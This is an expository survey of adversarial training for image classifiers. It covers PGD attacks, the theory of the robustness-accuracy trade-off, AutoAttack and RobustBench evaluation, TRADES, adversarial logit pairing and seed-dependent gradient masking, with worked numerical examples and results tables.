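# Instance reweighting, regularisation terms and mixed data: easing the robustness-accuracy trade-off in adversarial training

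## Adversarial training and its cost in accuracy

An image classifier takes the colour values of an image's pixels and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Neural networks do this well on ordinary photographs, but changes too small for a person to notice can make them fail. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that the model misclassifies it. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) trained a network in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network classified 93.81% of the test images correctly, but none of them after a ten-step attack had altered them.

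Adversarial training has withstood attempts to break it better than any other defence. It generates adversarial examples during training and fits the model to them with their correct labels. The trained model resists many attacks, but it usually misclassifies more unmodified images than an ordinary model does. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a named attack. Adversarial training raises robust accuracy but usually lowers clean accuracy, and many papers propose ways to reduce that loss.

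### How PGD finds an adversarial example

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change that an attacker may make to an input. Most experiments cap the change to each colour value, which is called an ℓ∞ limit. On CIFAR-10 the usual cap is 8/255, which means that each pixel's red, green and blue values, on a scale of 0 to 255, may each move up or down by at most 8. An image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values, and the attacker may change all of them at once. This definition of a small change is narrow because it leaves out, for example, most rotations and shifts of colour. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) treats robustness to changes within this limit as necessary but not sufficient.

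To find a harmful change, the attacker needs a measure of how wrong the model is. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, raises this loss in small steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start it from a random point within the budget and then repeat one update:

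$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $y$ its true label, $\theta$ the model's parameters, $\alpha$ the step size and $\mathcal S$ the set of allowed changes. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the rate at which the loss changes as each colour value increases. PGD keeps only the sign of each rate, so every value moves by the same amount in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any value outside the budget to the nearest allowed one.

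With a budget of 8, a colour value of 120 may range from 112 to 128. If the random start puts it at 123, the step size is 2 and the gradient stays positive, the value rises to 125, then 127, then 129, which the projection cuts back to 128. It stays there unless the gradient changes sign.

Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps in training on CIFAR-10 and 20 in their hardest test. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They therefore conjectured that attacks that use only gradients will not find points with much higher loss than PGD does.

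### The min-max loss of PGD-AT

Adversarial training places this search inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change $\delta$ that gives the current model the highest loss. The outer minimum is the training, which chooses parameters that keep this worst loss low on average over the data distribution $\mathcal D$. Standard adversarial training, or PGD-AT, approximates the maximum with PGD and then takes an ordinary gradient step on the parameters, using the perturbed image in place of the original. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut for smooth functions. Neural networks with the usual components are not smooth, and PGD only approximates the maximum, but the loss still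 fell steadily in the experiments. The method requires a lot of computation, since seven steps of PGD add seven gradient computations to each parameter update.

For example, in a three-class problem, a model might assign an image of class 1 the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) when it is clean and (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) after PGD perturbs it, which changes the prediction to class 2. Ordinary training would use the loss on the clean image, −ln 0.7 = 0.357, while PGD-AT uses the loss on the perturbed image, −ln 0.4 = 0.916.

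For cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the logits (the raw class scores before the model turns them into probabilities) equals the predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the true class's entry. This gives (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) for the clean image and (−0.6, 0.5, 0.1) for the perturbed one. A descent step moves against the gradient, so PGD-AT pushes the score of class 1 up twice as hard as ordinary training would, and most of the matching downward push falls on class 2. The PGD-AT loss does not include the clean prediction of 0.7, so it does not penalise an update that lowers that prediction.

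On CIFAR-10, the network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training. With PGD-AT, its clean accuracy was 87.3% and its accuracy under 20-step PGD was 45.8%. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes predicted the same class for every image, although the same networks reached good accuracy with ordinary training. Keeping a whole box around each image on the correct side requires a more complicated boundary than separating only the images, and a small network may be unable to represent it.

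### A toy model in which accuracy and robustness conflict

Limited capacity is one possible reason for the loss of eight points. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proposed a deeper one in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, using a problem simple enough to solve by hand. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal chance. One strong feature, $x_1$, equals $y$ with probability 0.95 and −$y$ otherwise. There are also $d$ weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1. With $d$ = 10,000 and $\eta = 3/\sqrt{d}$ = 0.03, a single weak feature has the correct sign only about 51% of the time.

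Together, the weak features predict the label well. The average of 10,000 of them still has mean 0.03 in the direction of the label, but its standard deviation shrinks to $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}$ = 0.01. The mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so the sign of the average gives the right label about 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained only for clean accuracy will therefore use the weak features and largely ignore the strong one.

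An attacker who can shift every feature by up to ε = 0.06 moves each weak feature against the label, so the mean of their average falls from +0.03 to −0.03. The same classifier is now right about 0.1% of the time. The strong feature takes only the values +1 and −1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, so choosing it for robustness lowers clean accuracy by 4.9 percentage points in this problem.

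Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\delta$, where $p$ is the probability that the strong feature matches the label. When $p = 0.95$, the factor $\frac{p}{1-p}$ is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%.

Without an attack, inputs with $x_1$ = +1 and weak features centred on −0.03 come from the 5% of class −1 whose strong feature is wrong. Under attack, they also come from the 95% of class +1 whose strong feature is right. A classifier that predicts −1 for these inputs is correct on the unmodified ones and wrong on the attacked ones, which are 19 times as common. The two groups have identical distributions, so more training data cannot separate them.

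Tsipras and colleagues found a matching pattern on real images. With few training images, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST's handwritten digits, because it acted as a form of data augmentation. As the training set grew, this benefit shrank, and eventually adversarial training lowered clean accuracy.

### Whether the trade-off is unavoidable

The theorem holds for one artificial distribution, and Yang and colleagues found that photographs differ from it in one important respect. They measured the distance between classes in four benchmark datasets as the largest difference in any single colour value, the same measure that defines the budget, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. Two images of different classes can share a perturbed version only if the distance between them is at most 2ε, and every distance in the following table is greater than that. The figures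 for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, leave out three faulty training images.

| Dataset | Twice the budget, 2ε | Smallest distance, training to training image of another class | Smallest distance, test to training image of another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

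They proved that when classes are separated in this way, a classifier with perfect clean and robust accuracy exists. It assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. On CIFAR-10, an unmodified image is at distance 0 from its own class and, going by the training set, at least 0.212 from any other. A perturbation within the budget of 8/255, or 0.031, changes each distance by at most 0.031. The true class is then at most 0.031 away and every other class at least 0.181 away, so the classification doesn't change. The argument doesn't apply to the toy model because its classes overlap. Normal distributions have infinite tails, and the strong feature is sometimes wrong.

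The proof shows that a good classifier exists but not how to find it. The construction needs the distance to every possible cat and every possible truck, while a training set holds only a sample of them. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that their measurements do not guarantee perfect accuracy on the full distribution, and attributed the practical difficulty to generalisation, the step from training images to new ones. Their results support this. Under ten-step PGD, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of about 93% on its training images but 43.51% on test images. Adding dropout, a common remedy for overfitting that switches off random parts of the network during training, raised clean accuracy from 83.51% to 85.20% but lowered robust accuracy slightly, from 43.51% to 43.07%. Most of the gap in clean accuracy remained, since ordinary training reached almost 94%.

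Tsipras and colleagues also argued that, even where a perfect classifier exists, the best current models may owe part of their accuracy to features that an attacker can manipulate, and that robust training stops models from using those features. The measured separation of the classes does not refute this weaker claim, which concerns what networks learn in practice.

*On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) studies two-class problems in which the classifier may take any shape. It compares the best robust classifier with the Bayes classifier, which makes the fewest errors on clean data. The distance between their decision regions is at most a constant times the budget ε when the Bayes classifier's boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε when the boundary may have corners. A small budget therefore moves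 the boundary only a little if the model is flexible enough. This supports the view that earlier impossibility results depended heavily on simple classes of models, such as linear ones.

The result bounds how far the boundary moves, but any movement can still reduce clean accuracy. For finite data, the guarantee also requires a number of samples that grows like $(1/\varepsilon)^{Cd}$, where $C$ is between 1.5 and 3 and $d$ is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values each, and a budget of 8/255, that number has thousands of digits, while the training set contains 50,000 images.

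By contrast, Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, proved that adversarial training can lower clean accuracy even with unlimited data when the inputs of each class follow a normal distribution. This happens because attacks change how the best classifier weights independent features. For clean data, the ideal weight of a feature is its mean divided by its variance, $\mu_i/\lambda_i$. Under attack, it becomes $\mu_i/(\lambda_i+\tau)$, where $\tau$ grows with the attack budget, so features with small means and small variances lose most of their influence.

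An example with two features shows the trade-off. The features have means 1 and 0.2 and variances 1 and 0.01, and the attacker can move the input by a total Euclidean distance of 0.54, which corresponds to $\tau$ = 1. The rule with the best clean accuracy has 98.7% clean accuracy and 0.5% robust accuracy, while the rule with the best robust accuracy has 86% and 69%. If the variances were equal, the two rules would be the same and there would be no trade-off. Kumano also measured the loss of clean accuracy on real images, using transformers that classify between two classes from a few examples. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%.

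These theorems are compatible because they start from different assumptions. Where classes overlap and the useful evidence is weak, some loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable. On the standard image benchmarks, the classes appear to be separate, so no known result implies a loss there, but no theorem shows how to prevent one with the available training images. Some researchers attribute the remaining loss to a shortage of data, which is the idea behind robust self-training. In either case, the size of the loss depends on the training method, so it makes sense to look for better methods.

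### Testing robust accuracy

Any claim to have eased the trade-off depends on measuring robust accuracy, which is easy to get wrong. An exact figure would require checking every allowed change to every test image, which is computationally intractable even for very small networks. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. The attack may have missed changes that would cause errors, so the result is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a weak attack overstates robust accuracy.

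PGD alone can be weak in this sense. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced the problem partly to its fixed step size. The loss often levels off below its maximum after a few iterations, so PGD with 1,000 steps may be no stronger than PGD with far fewer. They also faulted the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can vanish.

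The three-class image shows how. Multiplying all the model's logits by 100 does not change the ranking of the classes for any input, so every decision stays the same. But the clean probabilities change from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to values that differ from (1, 0, 0) only after more than 50 decimal places, and a computer working in single precision stores exactly (1, 0, 0). The gradient of the cross-entropy is then zero, PGD has no direction to follow, and the attack fails even though the model is no more robust than before. This is an instance of gradient masking, in which misleading gradients make a model seem more robust than it is. A training method can cause it even if its designers did not intend it.

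Croce and Hein replaced the cross-entropy with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits, the difference of logits ratio:

$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{\max_{j\neq y}z_j-z_y}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

The numerator is the score of the highest-scoring wrong class minus the true class's score $z_y$, which is the negative of the logit margin. The denominator is the highest score, $z_{(1)}$, minus the third-highest, $z_{(3)}$. The DLR is −0.644 for the clean image and +0.139 for the perturbed one, and a positive value always means a misclassification. Multiplying the logits by 100 leaves both values unchanged.

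AutoAttack, the test that they built, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD that starts with a large step and halves it when progress stalls, applied to the cross-entropy;
- the same adaptive PGD with a form of the DLR loss that aims at nine wrong classes in turn;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the decision;
- Square Attack, which tries random changes and uses no gradients, so that masked gradients do not stop it.

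An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Using different attacks matters because each one fails badly on some models. For one CIFAR-10 model with 81.30% clean accuracy, the apparent robust accuracy was 79.67% under adaptive PGD with the cross-entropy loss, but 41.16% with the DLR loss.

Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published models without random components. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported for 48 of them, and the difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' PGD-AT model fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%, so their conjecture about gradient attacks was nearly right for their own model. Another defence had reported 68.7% robust accuracy and 90.25% clean accuracy, both higher than PGD-AT's. AutoAttack cut its robust accuracy to 36.45%, below PGD-AT's, so the defence had traded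 robust accuracy for clean accuracy.

RobustBench is a public benchmark based on this test. Croce and colleagues run AutoAttack on submitted models, with the same budgets for everyone, and publish clean and robust accuracy side by side. They mark models trained on extra data, which gives an advantage on both measures. They exclude models whose gradients are generally zero, models with random components and models that solve an optimisation problem for each prediction, because these designs tend to obstruct attacks without adding robustness.

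A designer can overfit a defence to a fixed test by tuning it until it withstands AutoAttack's four attacks. RobustBench therefore accepts results from adaptive attacks, which target one particular defence, and lists the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. Its software also flags AutoAttack results that look unreliable. A high AutoAttack score is much better evidence of robustness than a high PGD score, but it is still an upper bound on the defence's true robust accuracy.

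### A general loss with three parts to change

PGD-AT treats every training example alike, looks only at its perturbed version and draws on nothing beyond the original training set. Each of these choices is open to revision. A single formula covers the alternatives:

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\,w_i\,\ell(\theta;\tilde x_i,y_i)+\lambda\,R(\theta;x_i,\tilde x_i,y_i)\Big]$$

The instance weight $w_i$ multiplies the loss $\ell$ of example $i$. The regularisation term $R$ penalises some behaviour of the model, such as a large difference between its predictions on clean and perturbed inputs, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The remaining part is the data, which includes the choice of images, the source of their labels, and how far the attack may move each training input $\tilde x_i$ from the original $x_i$. In PGD-AT, every $w_i$ is 1, $\lambda$ is 0, and each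 $\tilde x_i$ is the result of running PGD with the full budget on an image from the training set.

*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) lists remedies of all three kinds. TRADES adds a penalty, MART reweights examples, and robust self-training uses additional data. Many methods combine these changes. There is also a theoretical reason to expect the balance between clean and robust accuracy to depend partly on which examples are used in training and how heavily they are weighted. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) analyses a simple two-class task with "hard" examples, whose class signal is weaker than the perturbation budget. As more of them enter adversarial training, clean accuracy on hard test examples rises and robust accuracy on them falls.

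This report calls methods "input-space" if they work only through this formula and leave the architecture, the label set and the rule for updating the model's parameters unchanged. The usual classification, as given in *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), divides methods into changes to the data, the network and the training configuration. Input-space methods include most of the data changes and, from the training configuration, changes to the loss. They exclude, for instance, new network components and adversarial weight perturbation, which perturbs the model's parameters during training.

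For the three-class image, PGD-AT gives a loss term of 0.916. An instance weight of 2 raises this to 1.833 and doubles the image's contribution to the gradient. A penalty adds $\lambda R$ to the 0.916, and $R$ can depend on the clean prediction of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), which the PGD-AT term does not use. If the probability of class 1 falls steadily as the perturbation grows, a weaker perturbation would leave that probability between 0.4 and 0.7 and the loss between 0.916 and 0.357.

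## TRADES: a penalty for predictions that change under attack

The PGD-AT loss depends only on the perturbed image, so it offers no direct way to choose how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) proposed TRADES, which fits the model to the clean image and adds a penalty to the loss when the model's prediction changes under attack. A single number, β, controls the trade-off by setting the strength of the penalty.

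### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang and colleagues expressed a model's robust error, the share of images it misclassifies under attack, as the sum of two parts. The natural error is the share of images the model misclassifies even without an attack. The boundary error is the share it classifies correctly when clean but misclassifies under some perturbation within the budget.

Natural error is 1 minus clean accuracy, and robust error is 1 minus robust accuracy. The PGD-AT model of Mądry and colleagues had a natural error of 12.7% and a robust error of 54.2% under 20-step PGD. The difference, 41.5%, is the boundary error, so most of the images that the model misclassified under attack were ones it classified correctly without an attack.

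Reducing either the natural error or the boundary error can increase the other. Zhang and colleagues gave an example in which the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 and the classes alternate in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes exactly has no natural error, but every input lies within ε of a stripe's edge, so the boundary error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts "+1" has no boundary, so its boundary error is 0. Its natural error is 50%, which makes its robust error half that of the first classifier. The example depends on stripes narrower than 2ε, but the classes are more than 2ε apart in the image datasets that Yang and colleagues measured.

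### An upper bound for two classes

Both errors are counts, and a count has no useful gradient. Training needs a stand-in loss that changes gradually, and Zhang and colleagues looked for one that provably lies above the robust error. They worked with two classes, +1 and −1, and a model whose score $f(x)$ has the sign of the predicted class. For any β above 0, they proved that

$$\mathcal R_{\text{rob}}(f)-\mathcal R^*_{\text{nat}}\;\le\;\psi^{-1}\big(\mathcal R_\phi(f)-\mathcal R^*_\phi\big)+\mathbb E\max_{X'}\phi\big(\beta f(X)f(X')\big)$$

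Here $\mathcal R_{\text{rob}}$ is the robust error, $\mathcal R_{\text{nat}}$ is the natural error and $\phi$ is the stand-in loss, for example the hinge loss $\phi(a)=\max(0,1-a)$. $\mathcal R_\phi(f)$ is the average of $\phi(f(X)Y)$ over clean inputs $X$ with labels $Y$, and a star marks the lowest value any classifier can reach. The function $\psi^{-1}$ converts excess stand-in loss into excess error, and leaves the value unchanged for the hinge loss. The maximum is over all perturbed inputs $X'$ within the budget. The proof requires $\phi(0)$ to be at least 1 and $\phi$ to be "classification-calibrated", which roughly means that minimising it gives the classifier with the fewest errors.

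The first term on the right limits the natural error. The second limits the boundary error, because an input within reach of the boundary has a perturbed version whose score is zero or has the opposite sign. The product $f(X)f(X')$ is then zero or negative, so $\phi$ is at least 1. Suppose β = 1 and a clean input of class +1 has a score of 0.8. If an attack can push the score to −0.3, the product is −0.24 and the hinge loss is 1.24, while the input adds 1 to the count of boundary errors. If the attack can push the score only to 0.5, the hinge loss is still 0.6, although the input adds no boundary error.

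Only the first term uses the label. The second compares the model's outputs with each other, so it also works on unlabelled images, which later made TRADES a natural component of robust self-training.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that the bound cannot be improved in the worst case, because its two sides are almost equal for some distributions and classifiers. When they trained a network to tell handwritten 1s from 3s, the two sides differed by less than 0.007. But the robust error was only about 0.006, so the bound was about twice the error it bounds.

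### The loss for many classes

For problems with more than two classes, Zhang and colleagues replaced $\phi$ with a loss suited to many classes and dropped $\psi^{-1}$, leaving β to absorb its effect. The usual form of the result is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{TRADES}}=-\ln p_y(x)+\beta\max_{\tilde x}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\tilde x)\big),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

where $p(x)$ is the list of class probabilities for the clean image and $p(\tilde x)$ the list for the perturbed one. The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy on the clean image. The KL divergence is zero when the two predictions agree and grows as they move apart. The two-class theorem motivates this loss but does not cover it, so its performance is a matter for experiment.

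The running example has clean probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and perturbed probabilities (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), and class 1 is correct. If the TRADES attack finds the same perturbation, the divergence is

$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.4}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.1}=0.2085$$

With β = 6, the loss is 0.357 + 6 × 0.2085 = 1.608. The PGD-AT loss of 0.916 is on a different scale, so comparing the two values is not very informative. It is more useful to compare how each loss responds to a change in the model.

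Suppose that an update makes the model less confident, so that it predicts (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) for both versions of the image. The attack now fails, but the probability of the correct class on the clean image has dropped from 0.7 to 0.5. The penalty is now zero, so the TRADES loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.693. This is well below the earlier loss of 1.608 with β = 6, but above the earlier loss of 0.565 with β = 1. The update lowers the loss only if β is above about 1.6. The PGD-AT loss falls from 0.916 to 0.693 with no such threshold, because it does not depend on the clean prediction.

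Published versions of the formula differ slightly. Zhang and colleagues wrote β as 1/λ and the penalty as a cross-entropy between the two predictions. That cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the clean prediction, which measures how uncertain that prediction is. In the example, this gives 0.2085 + 0.802 = 1.010. The entropy does not depend on the perturbation, so the attack is the same, but including it in the training loss also penalises uncertain clean predictions. *SORA* (2026) puts the clean prediction first in the divergence, as above. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) puts the perturbed one first, which raises the divergence in the example to 0.234 and the loss to 1.76. Zhang and colleagues allowed either order.

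### How the inner attack differs from that of PGD-AT

Like PGD-AT, TRADES uses PGD to search for perturbations, but it maximises the divergence from the model's own clean prediction instead of the cross-entropy with the true label. The search therefore doesn't use the true label. *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021) describes TRADES as looking for the largest change in the predicted distribution rather than the most adversarial input.

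The two searches have similar effects on images that the model already classifies correctly, since moving away from the clean prediction usually means moving away from the right answer. They can differ when the clean prediction is wrong. If the model gives an image of class 1 the probabilities (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), a perturbation that changes them to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) has a divergence of 0.208, and the TRADES attack may select it. PGD-AT would avoid that perturbation because it corrects the mistake and lowers the cross-entropy from 1.204 to 0.511. The TRADES penalty then discourages a change that would improve the prediction. MART later addressed this weakness by treating misclassified examples separately.

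TRADES also starts its attack from a different point than PGD-AT. At the clean image, the divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is also zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Zhang and colleagues therefore added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 before the first step, a much smaller shift than PGD-AT's random start. On CIFAR-10, TRADES then took ten steps of 0.007 within a budget of 0.031, so five steps were enough to reach the edge from the centre.

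The search is essential to the penalty. Zhang and colleagues also trained a network with an older method that uses random noise where TRADES uses an attack, and it had 94.64% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 0.15% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. A model can give stable predictions under random noise and still change its answer in the few directions an attacker would choose.

### What β does to clean and robust accuracy

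Zhang and colleagues trained a medium-sized network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with ten values of β and tested each model with 20-step PGD. Six of them show the pattern:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (20-step PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Each increase in β raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy, but the trade-off became much less favourable at higher values. Robust accuracy rose by about four points for each point of clean accuracy lost between β = 0.1 and β = 1, but by less than half a point between β = 3 and β = 5. On MNIST, an easier task tested with a perturbation budget of 0.1, the same range of β raised robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

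Newer experiments with AutoAttack show the same diminishing returns. In *ExGrad*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a wider network on CIFAR-10 several times for each setting. Raising β from 3 to 6 increased average robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.51% to 49.53% and lowered clean accuracy from 84.94% to 84.21%. Raising β further to 9 added only 0.35 points of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by another 1.81 points.

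These figures support β = 6 as a reasonable choice for CIFAR-10, and it remains the common default. SORA uses it as the recommended value, and *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses it in its TRADES experiments. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) instead sets β to 1, arguing that tuning it would give TRADES an unfair advantage over standard adversarial training, which has no such parameter. This keeps the comparison simple but tests TRADES with a weak penalty.

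### The published model under stronger attacks

For their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues used the same type of network as Mądry and colleagues, a wide residual network with 34 layers. With β = 1, TRADES reached 88.64% clean accuracy and 49.14% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for the PGD-AT model. With β = 6, clean accuracy fell to 84.92% and robust accuracy rose to 56.61%. Running PGD for 1,000 steps reduced robust accuracy only slightly, to 56.43%. TRADES also won the defence track of the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which drew about 2,000 submissions. Attackers needed perturbations 11.41% larger on average to fool the winning entry than to fool the runner-up.

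The result was less secure than its stability under 1,000 steps suggested. Zhang, Yu and colleagues published their code, the trained model and a list of the strongest attacks run on it. AutoAttack lowered the model's robust accuracy to 53.08%, and the strongest attack on the list lowered it to 52.92%. Much of the drop is explained by which loss the attacker maximises. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports 55.21% robust accuracy after a 100-step attack on the cross-entropy and 53.94% after an equally long attack on the logit margin.

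The fall of 3.5 points is modest, and under AutoAttack the model still scored about nine points above the PGD-AT model's 44.04%. But the penalty does not explain all of that advantage. Rice and colleagues found in 2020 that PGD-AT could match TRADES if training stopped before the model overfitted to the training attacks, as Pang, Yang and colleagues recount in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*. TRADES itself had used early stopping.

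Gowal and colleagues then used early stopping with both methods and tested them with the same strong attacks. TRADES still had slightly higher robust accuracy (51.91% against 50.80%), but its clean accuracy was lower (82.74% against 84.85%). They noted that this disagreed with Rice and colleagues' finding, but the gap of about one point in robust accuracy is far smaller than the original nine. In Ye and colleagues' experiments with β = 6, TRADES led by only 0.4 points in robust accuracy, although it also had higher clean accuracy.

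### Adversarial logit pairing, an earlier penalty

TRADES was not the first method to penalise differences between clean and perturbed outputs. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, had added a similar term to adversarial training. Their reasoning was that ordinary adversarial training gives an image and its perturbed version the same label, but gives the model no sign that the two are closer to each other than to other images of the class. Adversarial logit pairing, or ALP, supplies that information by penalising the distance between their logits:

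$$\mathcal L_{\text{ALP}}=J+\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big\|z(x_i)-z(\tilde x_i)\big\|^2$$

Here $J$ is the adversarial training loss on a batch of $m$ images, which in practice mixes clean and perturbed ones, and $z$ is the vector of logits.

Kannan and colleagues tested ALP on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using targeted attacks, which try to make the model output one particular wrong class. They reported that, with a budget of 16/255, ALP classified 27.9% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 3.9% for their version of adversarial training. But their attacks took at most ten steps of at most 2/255 each, so they could change a colour value by at most 20/255 in total. That left little room to correct a step in the wrong direction.

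Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran longer attacks on the model that Kannan and colleagues had released. Accuracy dropped markedly when they raised the number of steps from 20 to 100. With up to 1,000 steps, the model classified only 0.6% of the images correctly, and it assigned 98.6% of them to the wrong class the attacker had chosen. Plots of the loss around individual images showed a bumpier surface than an ordinary model's. Gradient steps made slower progress on this surface but still succeeded. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result for the released model but said that their published figures came from different models, which they had not released.

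Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested ALP more broadly in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* and confirmed only a small part of its claimed robustness. They attacked a second released model, for Tiny ImageNet. Its accuracy fell from 31.8% under a ten-step attack to 10.0% under 400 larger steps, and to 3.6% when they repeated the attack from 100 random starting points. They also trained their own CIFAR-10 models and attacked them with twice the usual budget. When half of the training images were adversarial, ALP raised robust accuracy from 7.3% to 10.5% and lowered clean accuracy from 73.8% to 70.4%. When all of them were adversarial, robust accuracy was almost the same with ALP (6.4%) as without it (6.7%). Since they tested on only 1,000 images, differences of a point or less mean little.

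One difference between TRADES and ALP is how they choose perturbations. ALP attacks the classification loss and then penalises the resulting distance between the clean and perturbed logits, while TRADES searches for the perturbation that maximises its penalty. A model trained with ALP can therefore still produce very different outputs for a clean input and a nearby point that the training attack does not reach.

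The second difference is that TRADES measures distance with the KL divergence between probabilities, while ALP uses the squared distance between logits. In the running example, adding 5 to every logit of the perturbed image leaves its probabilities unchanged, so the KL divergence stays at 0.2085, but the squared distance rises from 1.15 to 79.7. ALP thus penalises some changes that have no effect on the prediction. Zhang and colleagues stressed this second difference because their theory requires a classification-calibrated loss, and the squared distance is not classification-calibrated.

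No experiment has shown which difference matters more. Engstrom and colleagues had also criticised ALP for fitting the model to clean images, whereas PGD-AT solves a pure min-max problem. TRADES also fits the model to clean images and has held up much better, so that feature alone cannot explain ALP's failure.

### Unstable training runs

The published TRADES model shows little sign of the gradient masking that undermined ALP. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) reports that TRADES does not suffer from it and that simple PGD is about as effective as stronger attacks. But those tests concerned individual trained models, and the outcome can change with the random seed, which determines choices such as the initial parameters and the order of the images.

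Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that some seeds produce models with strongly masked gradients. They trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with β = 3 and 256 images per parameter update, and compared accuracy under ten-step PGD with accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Run | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
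| Regular | 24.4% | 20.3% | 4.1 points |
| Unstable | 28.7% | 10.4% | 18.3 points |

Seven of ten seeds gave unstable runs. The unstable model scores higher under PGD but has about half the true robustness of the regular one. Researchers commonly train several models and keep the one with the highest PGD score on validation images, so they would tend to choose an unstable model.

None of the runs with β = 6 was unstable. Smaller batches, higher learning rates and more classes made instability more likely. The effect of β is consistent with the loss, since a low β puts a smaller penalty on predictions that change under attack. But the weaker penalty cannot be the whole explanation, because on its own it would lower robust accuracy on every test, and here the PGD score rose.

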